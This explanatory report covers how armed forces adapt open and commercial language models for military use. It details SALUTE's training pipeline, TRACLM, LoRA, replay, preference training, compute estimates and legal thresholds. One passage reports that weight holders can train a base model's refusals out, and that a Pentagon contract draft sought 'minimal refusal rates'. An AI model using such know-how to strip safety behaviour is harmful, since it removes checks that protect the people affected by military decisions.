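# Military adaptation of open and commercial AI models with modest computing power

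## What does adapting a foundation model for military use mean?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Familiar examples are the language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Armed forces rarely train such a model from scratch. They download an existing one, called the base model, or get it under a contract with the company that made it. They then adapt it with military text, further training and links to their own documents and software. The result is a military derivative.

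Groups in several countries have adapted foundation models for military use. Researchers linked to China's military built ChatBIT on a model that Meta had released. A US Army research center made three generations of a model called TRACLM, which *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes in detail. In *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two South Korean universities and the arms maker Hanwha Systems, researchers trained a Chinese model, Qwen3-8B, on American military doctrine. In France, *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) describes a competition entry that adapted a model from the French company Mistral to defense.

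### Weights, training and access

All of these models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is called a weight, or parameter, and even a small language model has billions of weights.

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest training run, the network reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token. A token is a word or part of one, about three quarters of an English word on average. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, code and a fair amount of reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips,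 and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Fine-tuning fixes this by training the model further on examples of the desired behavior or knowledge, often pairs of questions and good answers. It uses far less data than pretraining.

What an outsider can do with a finished model depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it offline on their own machines, and retrain it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send text and get text back through an interface called an API. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, describes arrangements in between. A government can pay for a private copy inside a computing environment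 it has approved, or license a company's base model and fine-tune it there. The guide also warns that most models marketed as "open-source" are only open-weight, meaning that the weights are public but much of the training data and process is not.

### From prompts to retraining

Adaptation runs from typing better instructions to retraining the whole network, and most serious projects combine several methods.

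The simplest form of adaptation changes only the text that goes into the model. A user writes instructions into the prompt, perhaps with two or three examples of the report format a headquarters wants. This works with any kind of access to the model, even a chat window. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) explains that a model served through a commercial cloud keeps nothing between calls, so the software has to resend the whole conversation every time. The method is also unreliable. When Johansson and Riihonen asked Microsoft's Copilot the same questions about military uses on different days, they got different answers for no apparent reason.

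Retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The software searches an index of, say, maintenance manuals for the passages that best match the user's question, then adds them to the prompt along with the question. The model answers from this text, which may never have been in its training data, so updating its knowledge means updating the index. In principle, retrieval needs no more access to the model than prompting does, but the software sends the retrieved passages to wherever the model runs, so secret documents require a model in an environment cleared for them.

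Of the ways to change the model itself, fine-tuning a few added parameters takes the least computing power. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new numbers alongside them. A typical block of weights might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the original and corrects it. The two grids hold 131,072 numbers to train, under one percent of the number in the block. Whoever adapts the model needs either its weights or a developer that sells tuning as a service. Johansson and Riihonen describe such a service on Microsoft's cloud, where the customer uploads examples and makes a few calls to the API.

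Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. It requires access to the weights, or a developer willing to run the training, and enough chip memory to hold the model along with the gradients and optimizer data used in training. Ruiz and Sell did this on local hardware for models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. For models ten times that size, they point to a variant of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights so that training fits on consumer-grade graphics chips.

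Continual pretraining also changes the weights, usually all of them. The model learns to predict the next token, as in the original pretraining, but from raw specialist text. This requires access to the weights, preferably from before the developer trained the model to chat. The second generation of TRACLM underwent continual pretraining on Army doctrine before fine-tuning on questions and answers. Park and colleagues used about 107 million tokens of doctrine and government documents for their continual pretraining.

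Distillation differs from the other methods because it is defined by the source of its training examples. One model, the teacher, produces outputs, and the adapter trains another model, the student, on them. This changes the student's weights but requires only ordinary access to the teacher's answers, so some of a closed model's ability can pass to an open one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have trained highly capable students on as few as 1,000 examples. For the third TRACLM, Ruiz and Sell used a larger open model to turn the Army's publications into roughly 500,000 question-and-answer pairs. That is distillation in the broad sense, though the facts in the answers came from the publications and the teacher mostly rewrote them.

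### Counting the computing

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. For language models a short rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out the rule, and *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open-weight coding model, explains where the six comes from. To process one token, the network performs two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations, another four. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, and it somewhat overstates the computation LoRA needs, because frozen weights need no corrections.

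Training a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over 80 million tokens of text, roughly the size of the Army's doctrine collection, takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^7), or about 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, 25,000 times as much.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that extra obligations should apply to a model. The best-known thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's law on frontier models.

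### Why adapt, and what it costs

Training a model from scratch is prohibitively expensive, which is the reason Ruiz and Sell give for starting from someone else's. The shortage of military text matters as much. Their 80 million tokens came from more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, but even a small model needs trillions for pretraining. An army that wanted its own foundation model would have to train it mainly on the same public text as everyone else, and would pay for general abilities that it can download for free.

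Staff and chips are also in short supply. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 to study generative AI, found that even the most advanced pilot projects lacked computing power. The Department of Defense's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) recommended using commercial products and reserving the department's own research for military tasks that those products can't do well enough. Department slides from 2024 describe around 45 pretrained language models that staff could copy and fine-tune, kept in a repository on Advana, the department's data platform.

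Adapting an existing model is also fast. The final training run of the third TRACLM took 26 hours on four chips, or nearly 72 hours including the time to generate the training examples. Each new version started from a newer base model than the last, so the Army benefited from two upgrades that others had paid for. A military that spends a year or more pretraining its own model risks ending up with a worse one than those it could then download for free.

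Air-gapped networks, which have no connection to public ones, are often given as a further reason to adapt an existing model rather than pretrain one. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that sells military models, argues that an enemy can destroy a data center or the link to it, and that secrecy rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime. These are reasons to avoid depending on a distant server, but they don't count against pretraining. They do limit a force that cannot afford to pretrain to either weights it can bring onto its own network or a government edition, a version of a commercial model supplied only to government customers. DW reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their commercial AI models on its classified networks.

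The Army's experience shows why a general model alone was not enough. In 2022 its analysts ran a small open model on classified networks to summarize and sort documents from a large experiment. The model did well on many of them but did worse on text full of Army jargon and equipment descriptions.

In exchange, the adapter gives up the choice of training data, which it usually cannot inspect either. If it picks an open-weight model, it also starts with one that lags the best closed models by several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

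An adapted model also inherits the base model's behavior, including its refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a safety test built around military questions, found outright refusals rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B had one of the higher refusal rates, at nine questions, or 1.7 percent. But refusals tended to cluster in high-stakes questions, such as when rules of engagement permit an attack or how to handle detainees. Anyone who holds the model's weights can try to train the refusals out, while a customer of a closed model has to negotiate with the provider. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a contract document that calls for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the wording came from a draft and is absent from the final agreement. A government lawyer had first confirmed the document as the signed version, then told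 The Intercept to disregard that confirmation.

Dependence on a supplier is the larger risk, and the Pentagon has experienced it with Anthropic. The company wanted its contract to rule out certain uses in mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. Downloaded weights are safer because nobody can recall them, though a developer can decline to publish the next version. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI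 Debate* lists supplier diversity among the possible benefits of open models, based on evidence that CSIS calls preliminary.

### What militaries use the models for

Office work with documents is the use best supported by evidence. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. The platform launched with a version of Google's Gemini that includes retrieval and that the Pentagon cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. According to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*, Michael has praised the platform for drafting reports that the Pentagon owes Congress. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a newer pilot that applies AI to classifying and handling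 sensitive material.

Some uses are closer to operations. Biddle reports that the 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic name logistics, intelligence decision-making and "warfighting". Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) describes Pentagon contracts under which Scale AI works on war planning and assessing bomb damage. FitzGerald and colleagues name battlefield medicine, vehicle maintenance and the synthesis of military plans as uses for their model, and they also test it on cyber operations. These are uses that a vendor designed for, which is weaker evidence of actual use than a report from a unit in the field.

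There is even less public information about using models to write software. War on the Rocks has published a proposal to give the department's in-house programmers commercial models and coding agents. One official told Vincent in September 2026 that GenAI.mil offered no API and no way to build agents, and that as much could be done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems.

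## How is a military model built from an existing one?

SALUTE, the South Korean project that trained a Chinese model on American doctrine, is a useful example because Park and colleagues published the data sources, settings and running time of every stage. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained but not yet taught to chat. They continued its pretraining on military documents, fine-tuned it on questions and answers, and then applied preference training, which steers a model toward better answers. Training the finished model, Salute-LLM, took about 166 chip-hours on two or three of Nvidia's B200 chips.

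### Collecting and cleaning the text

The team downloaded 8,119 public documents, containing about 126 million tokens, from the websites of the US armed services and the Department of War. Marine Corps documents account for 52 million tokens, Army documents for 45 million and Air Force documents for 25 million. The 37 Space Force documents contain about 150,000 tokens.

The team used software to convert the PDFs to text while keeping the headings, then split the text into chunks at section boundaries so that a chunk would not run from the middle of one procedure into the middle of the next. They removed tables of contents, reference lists and near-duplicate chunks, which left 121 million tokens.

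That was far too much to check by hand, so the team had a larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model grade a sample of 15,000 chunks. It graded each chunk once for usefulness to a military model and once for text quality, then combined the grades into a score from 0 to 10. Running the large model over the whole corpus would have taken too much computing power, so the team trained a small model to imitate its scores and used the small model to drop the worst 15 percent, leaving about 107 million tokens.

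Stricter filtering lowered the model's score. After continual pretraining on a corpus with 30 percent of the text removed, the model scored 76.4 percent on the project's multiple-choice test, compared with 78.5 percent when 15 percent was removed and 77.6 percent with no filtering. These differences are small, but they suggest that strict filtering hurts when a project has so little text.

### Continual pretraining and forgetting

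Continual pretraining was the shortest stage, taking about two hours for one pass over the corpus. The team mixed in 10.2 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, so nearly a tenth of the text was unrelated to defense.

They did this to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network learned before. When a network trains on military text, the algorithm changes whichever weights reduce the error on that text, even if the same weights also helped with arithmetic. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces research on the problem back to at least 1989 and describes replay as the most widely adopted defense. Replay mixes general data into the new training, so that the algorithm also reduces errors on general material.

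Alibaba has not released Qwen3's pretraining data, which would be the obvious data to replay. An army that has only the weights can replay other text instead, and this seems to work. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that replaying open web text greatly reduced forgetting, even though it was not the original data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text generated by the model itself worked as well as real pretraining data.

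More surprisingly, replay can also improve performance on the new subject. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models of 150 million parameters on web text and 4 million tokens of a target subject, holding the total amount of training fixed. In the best case, mixing web text into the final stage lowered error on the target subject as much as having 1.87 times the target data would have. For computer code, the gain was equivalent to having only 1.09 times the data. Replay helped most when the subject was rare in the earlier training. That is plausibly true of much military writing, though the doctrine in SALUTE has been on the public web for years.

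In SALUTE's continual pretraining, replay raised the average on general tests from 61.7 to 63.0 and left the military multiple-choice score where it was.

### Generating a quarter of a million questions

The team used the 30-billion-parameter Qwen to generate about 255,000 question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning. The source texts were a random tenth of the doctrine chunks and about 89,000 official news stories and press releases covering ten years.

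The model either discarded each chunk or chose a type of question that the text could support, such as explaining a concept or listing the steps of a process. For each chunk it kept, it then wrote several questions that a reader could understand without seeing the source. Search software found three related chunks for each question, and the model wrote an answer based mainly on the original chunk, using the others only to support or clarify it. For example, the answer to a question about the six steps of dynamic targeting lists find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

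Almost two thirds of the pairs came from the news, so Salute-LLM learned recent facts as well as doctrine. Park and colleagues give the example of a test question about why Secretary Hegseth objects to officers needing a "blemish-free record". Salute-LLM answered correctly, but the unadapted Qwen3-8B answered that the person associated with such discussions was Lloyd Austin, Hegseth's predecessor. Some of Salute-LLM's advantage on the test probably comes from such recent facts, which a news search could have supplied.

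The team fine-tuned the model in two stages. They first trained it for two passes on the military pairs mixed with 939,000 general examples from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open set of data and methods for turning pretrained models into assistants. They then trained it for one more pass on all the military pairs and only 100,000 general examples, which raised the military share from about a fifth to nearly three quarters.

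Replay mattered far more in fine-tuning than in continual pretraining. A version fine-tuned on military pairs alone averaged 56.0 on the general tests, against 61.7 for the version that also trained on general examples. It also did worse on the military multiple-choice test, scoring 81.6 percent against 85.1. That fits Kotha and Liang's finding, but replay may not be the only cause, because the version without it went through the military pairs twice and the other version three times.

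### Preference training

The last stage used direct preference optimization, or DPO. Each training example contains a question, a better answer and a worse one. Older methods first train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to skip both steps and train on the pairs directly. For each pair, training minimizes

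loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

In this formula, p is the probability the model gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy made before the stage began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio p/p₀ for the better answer rises relative to the same ratio for the worse answer. The constant β, which SALUTE set at 0.1, controls how closely the model must stay to the copy.

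The team took 19,000 answers from the fine-tuning set to serve as the better answers in the military preference pairs. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen then wrote a fluent but flawed alternative to each, for instance by leaving out a condition or mixing up two procedures. The team also added 273,000 general preference pairs from the Tulu project. Because most of the data in this stage was general, the military pairs served as the replay data, included to preserve the model's military knowledge. The multiple-choice score rose from 85.1 percent to 86.0 with the military pairs and fell to 84.1 without them.

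### What the stages added

To test the model, the team held back 1,200 chunks from all training and generated questions from them in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5 screened the questions, leaving 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open-ended questions. Another OpenAI model graded the open-ended answers, and the team converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.0 percent, Salute-LLM 86.0, Qwen3-30B 78.1 and GPT-5 92.2. Salute-LLM beat Qwen3-30B, the larger model that had written its training examples. The size difference is partly nominal, because *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the larger model as a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights on any one token. The base model is also a weak baseline. Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen3-8B scored 77.3 percent, so ordinary training as an assistant accounts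 for about 5 of the 14 points between the base model and Salute-LLM. For a military that could download the chat version, the gain from adaptation is about 9 points.

The team also trained versions that skipped stages:

| Training after Qwen3-8B-Base | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (0–100) | General tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| Continual pretraining only | 78.5 | 60.7 | 63.0 |
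| Fine-tuning only | 80.3 | 62.1 | 61.1 |
| Continual pretraining, then fine-tuning | 85.1 | 63.5 | 61.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 84.6 | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| All stages | 86.0 | 64.5 | 64.7 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the stages complement each other. The table supports this less strongly for continual pretraining than for the other stages. Continual pretraining adds almost 5 points on multiple choice if training stops at fine-tuning, but only 1.4 points if preference training follows. That is 14 questions out of 973, which could be due to chance. The developers of EdgeRunner 20B, the American military model, left continual pretraining out. But it used only 4 of the 166 chip-hours spent on SALUTE, so there was little reason to skip it there.

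Salute-LLM is slightly worse at general tasks than the base model, averaging 63.4 against 64.0 on the five tests that both took. Its average in the last column is higher only because the averages in the top two rows leave out a test of instruction-following that the others include. It also follows instructions less reliably than Alibaba's chat version, with 71.0 percent against 76.3. These losses are small compared with the gain of 14 points on the military test.

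### Would retrieval have done as well?

An appendix compares Salute-LLM with the chat version of Qwen3-8B, which was given retrieval but no further training. For each question, search software supplied the three best-matching chunks of text. Retrieval raised Qwen3-8B's multiple-choice score from 77.3 to 80.9 percent, still 5 points below Salute-LLM's, and its average response time from 0.37 to 3.94 seconds.

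The test put retrieval at a disadvantage, though. To avoid giving away the answers, the team removed from the search index every chunk that had served as the source of a question. The software could find related passages but not the one that held the answer, which a staff officer searching a manual would expect it to find. The comparison shows that training gives a model knowledge that carries over to unseen passages, but it is little help in judging whether an army with a well-indexed library needs to train a model at all. Park and colleagues also give no score for Salute-LLM with retrieval, which may be the best combination.

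The test favors Salute-LLM in another way, because the same Qwen model wrote both the training and test questions, using the same categories and kinds of source. Some of the gain could come from familiarity with the question style. GPT-5's score is also slightly inflated, because GPT-5 had screened out questions whose answers it judged wrong.

Human checks give some reassurance. Two evaluators with defense experience graded answers to 100 of the open-ended questions and ranked the models in the same order as the automatic grader did, with Salute-LLM at 62.8, Qwen3-30B at 59.5 and Qwen3-8B at 55.4. Five practitioners from a defense company audited 400 test questions and accepted all of them, but the rules let each practitioner overlook one failed criterion per question. Hanwha Systems, which employs three of the authors, paid for 96 percent of the work.

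The team acknowledges that its sources are public, in English and mostly American, so the model has little information about other countries' doctrine and none about classified procedures. It also notes that models did most of the generating, filtering and grading, and that it tried only one recipe at one model size. The team is releasing the model for research and says it is not meant for real operations.

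### LoRA, the cheaper way to change a model

SALUTE's training changed every weight at every stage and used up to 174 gigabytes of memory on each chip. LoRA needs much less memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* while adapting GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

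W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the user chooses, and α is a fixed scaling constant. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The correction is therefore zero at first, so the model begins exactly as its developer left it.

For a d × k matrix, LoRA at rank r trains r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, a size that Qwen3-8B also contains, this comes to 0.8 percent of the full count at rank 16 and 12.5 percent at rank 256 (256 × 8,192 = 2,097,152 numbers).

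Hu and colleagues argued that so few numbers suffice because adapting a pretrained model requires only a simple, low-rank change. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), however, found that full fine-tuning makes changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA correction. A simpler change may still be enough.

LoRA mainly saves memory, because frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer data. For GPT-3, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The trained correction took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. A headquarters could keep one copy of the model and swap in separate corrections for logistics and intelligence. If it instead added a correction permanently to the original weights, the adapted model would run as fast as the original.

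LoRA lets a group work with fewer or smaller chips, but it reduces the number of operations by only about a third. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts the multiply-and-add operations for each token in a square matrix with N rows. Full fine-tuning performs 3N². LoRA skips only the N² operations that work out the changes to the frozen weights, and adds about 6Nr for its thin matrices, where r is their rank. With N at 4,096 and r at 16, LoRA performs 67 percent as many operations as full fine-tuning.

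How much quality LoRA gives up compared with full fine-tuning depends on the amount of training data. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, including Tulu 3, as long as it was applied to all of the model's layers. Hu and colleagues had applied it only to the attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to one another, and that turned out to work less well. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a gap of 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points between the two methods on tasks with more than 1,000 examples when both use the same training procedure.

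Continual pretraining is harder for LoRA because the model has more to learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning at this task, even at rank 256, but it also forgot less. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the LoRA model scored 0.617 on tests of general ability and the fully trained model scored 0.545. After training on mathematical text, the two scored almost the same. Forgetting can be serious even with LoRA, so replay is still needed.

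SALUTE's corpus is small by these standards. Thinking Machines Lab cites research showing that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit per token. By that rough measure, the 107 million tokens of doctrine contain about 107 million bits. A rank-256 LoRA correction to every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model has about 700 million parameters, which could store about 1.4 billion bits. LoRA might therefore have been enough for all of SALUTE's continual pretraining, but Park and colleagues do not report trying it.

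### TRACLM and the value of a newer base

The US Army's TRACLM project had carried out a simpler version of this process by 2024. Ruiz and Sell built each of their three models on a different base, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the base contributed.

The first model started as RedPajama, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and underwent one pass of continual pretraining on barely cleaned text from Army publications. Training took 18 hours on 16 older chips. The error stopped falling within the first quarter of the run, and the resulting model could not reliably follow instructions.

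The second model started from Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. Ruiz and Sell removed tables of contents and similar clutter from the training text, repeated the continual pretraining, and then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general questions and answers. The model could chat, but it handled follow-up questions poorly. Ruiz and Sell suspected the fine-tuning set was too small and, more importantly, contained nothing about the Army.

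For the third model, the team switched to Mistral 7B and dropped continual pretraining as a separate stage. A larger Mistral model wrote the Army questions and answers and graded them itself, making up to ten attempts at each type of question before abandoning a passage. The team mixed these pairs with 300,000 general ones and trained on all of them at once. The resulting model kept its base model's limit of 4,096 tokens of text at a time, so it could not summarize long transcripts. Its answers also sometimes named OpenAI as its maker, an error it learned from the general examples.

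The team tested the models on MilBench, a private set of Army tests that they built. The second model averaged 57.5 on its five Army tests, and the third averaged 74.6. But Mistral's own chat version, with no Army training from the team, averaged 67.7, so downloading a newer model would have given more than half of the improvement. This share is approximate because Ruiz and Sell changed the base model, the data and the training method together. *Mistral 7B* (2023) had already reported that the Mistral model beat Llama 2, including a version nearly twice its size, on every benchmark.

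The most telling of the five tests has 577 questions from West Point courses and the Army's staff college. TRACLM's third version scored 69.9 percent on it. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which the team had not trained on Army material, scored 72.9 percent, a difference of 17 questions. TRACLM still clearly beat Llama 3 on the average of the five tests, largely because of a test of whether one sentence correctly follows another. Meta had released Llama 3 in April 2024, the same month the Army team last downloaded its doctrine. By then the half-million question-and-answer pairs were arguably more valuable than the model itself, because the Army could use them again to train the next base model.

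## How much computing does military fine-tuning need?

Park and colleagues recorded the chip time for every stage of SALUTE. Continual pretraining took about 4 chip-hours, the two rounds of fine-tuning took 80 and 22, and preference training took 60. Multiplying the total by the chip's top speed gives an upper limit on the number of operations.

NVIDIA lists 36 × 10^15 operations per second for a server with eight B200 chips, in the 16-bit number format common in training. That figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips weights set to zero and that ordinary training doesn't use. Without it the speed is half, which works out at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip. Lenovo Press gives the same number in its specifications for servers built on the B200. The ceiling for SALUTE is therefore

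166 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP

Chips run well below their peak speed during training because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates that Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained at 49 percent of peak. If SALUTE trained at 40 percent of peak, it used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

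Even that estimate is probably too high. Continual pretraining covered about 117 million tokens, so it needed about 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP by the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens (6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.17 × 10^8)). The four chip-hours it used could have supplied 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP at full speed, so the chips ran at roughly 17 percent of peak. Fine-tuning speed also varied, from about 30,000 examples per chip-hour in the first round to only about 16,000 in the second. If the chips ran at 17 percent of peak throughout, the total was closer to 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The comparisons below use the higher estimate.

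Renting the chips for the 166 chip-hours would have cost between $600 and $1,600, excluding staff, failed attempts and any secure facility. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts a B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which averages prices from many cloud providers, lists $3.68 beside its April 2026 data. The two sources measure different things, and prices may also have risen between April and November.

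### ChatBIT and EdgeRunner 20B

For the other two models the number of training tokens is a guess.

ChatBIT started from Meta's LLaMA-13B, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, report about 100,000 dialogue records. Assume 1,000 tokens per dialogue, which is generous but allows for the way LLaMA breaks Chinese characters into several tokens. Assume also three passes over the data and training of all the weights. That gives 300 million tokens:

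6 × (13 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

A single A100, the Nvidia chip Meta used for LLaMA, could do this fine-tuning in under two days at half its peak speed. If every dialogue had filled the 2,048 tokens that LLaMA can handle at once, the fine-tuning would have needed about twice as much computing. LoRA would have cut the computing needed by around a third.

EdgeRunner 20B started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture of experts. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them on each token, and only those active parameters count in the rule. FitzGerald and colleagues trained it for ten passes over 1.6 million records. The sample questions and answers they print run from a few dozen words to well over a hundred, so 250 tokens per record, including the template text around each one, is a reasonable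 assumption. Ten passes then come to 4 billion tokens:

6 × (3.6 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP

The team packed its records into sequences of 4,096 tokens. The run therefore used at most 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, the amount it would have used if each record had filled a whole sequence.

### Comparison with pretraining and with the legal thresholds

The computing used to pretrain the base models is easier to estimate. *LLaMA* (2023) reports 135,168 A100 chip-hours for the 13-billion-parameter model. Exxact's *Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs* lists the A100 at 624 × 10^12 operations per second with sparsity, so 312 × 10^12 without. If the 13-billion-parameter model ran at the 49 percent efficiency of the larger LLaMA, its pretraining took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

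*Qwen3 Technical Report* says Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 models in three stages, using over 30 trillion tokens in the first, about 5 trillion in the second and hundreds of billions in the third. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) gives the total as approximately 36 trillion. At that total, pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI has not published a token count for gpt-oss-20b, but at an assumed 10 trillion tokens, its pretraining would have taken 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

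The table divides these totals by the computing used in each adaptation, and does the same for four figures from law and official guidance. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the Californian one is 10^26 FLOP. The two smaller figures come from European Commission guidance on when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. They apply when the original model's training compute is unknown.

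| | ChatBIT | EdgeRunner 20B | Salute-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10^19 | 8.6 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^20 |
| Pretraining of the base model (FLOP) | 7.5 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining ÷ adaptation | 3,200 | 2,500 | 3,400 |
| 3.3 × 10^22 ÷ adaptation | 1,400 | 380 | 66 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ adaptation | 140,000 | 38,000 | 6,600 |
| 10^25 ÷ adaptation | 430,000 | 120,000 | 20,000 |
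| 10^26 ÷ adaptation | 4.3 million | 1.2 million | 200,000 |

The ratios in the third row are similar partly by chance, since two of the three adaptation figures depend on guessed token counts. All three figures are so far below the thresholds that the guesses don't affect that comparison. The smallest of the four thresholds is 23 times even the upper limit for EdgeRunner 20B, and 25 times the figure for SALUTE at an impossible 100 percent efficiency.

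### How much text would it take to cross a threshold?

All three base models are small. A military could instead adapt one of the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports in a later revision that this model has one trillion parameters, with 32 billion active on any token. Each training token then takes 6 × (32 × 10^9), or 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP, about four times as much as in SALUTE. Dividing each threshold by that number gives the tokens needed to reach it. The last two columns assume B200 chips at 40 percent of peak and the two rental prices above.

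| Threshold (FLOP) | Training tokens needed | B200 chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^22 | 170 billion | 10,000 | $37,000–97,000 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | 17 trillion | 1 million | $3.7–9.7 million |
| 10^25 | 52 trillion | 3.1 million | $11–29 million |
| 10^26 | 520 trillion | 31 million | $110–290 million |

Reaching even the lowest figure would take about 1,600 passes over SALUTE's 107 million tokens of doctrine, and the model would stop learning anything useful long before then. Reaching 10^25 would take more than three times the 15 trillion tokens that the survey lists for Kimi K2.5's pretraining.

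Money is a weaker barrier than the shortage of text worth training on. A large defense ministry could pay $29 million if it had a reason to, and a university laboratory could afford $97,000.

Dense models, which use every weight on every token, reach the thresholds with fewer tokens. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, would pass 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP with 14 billion tokens and 10^25 with about 4 trillion. A well-funded project could conceivably use 14 billion tokens if it mixed military text with a lot of general replay data.

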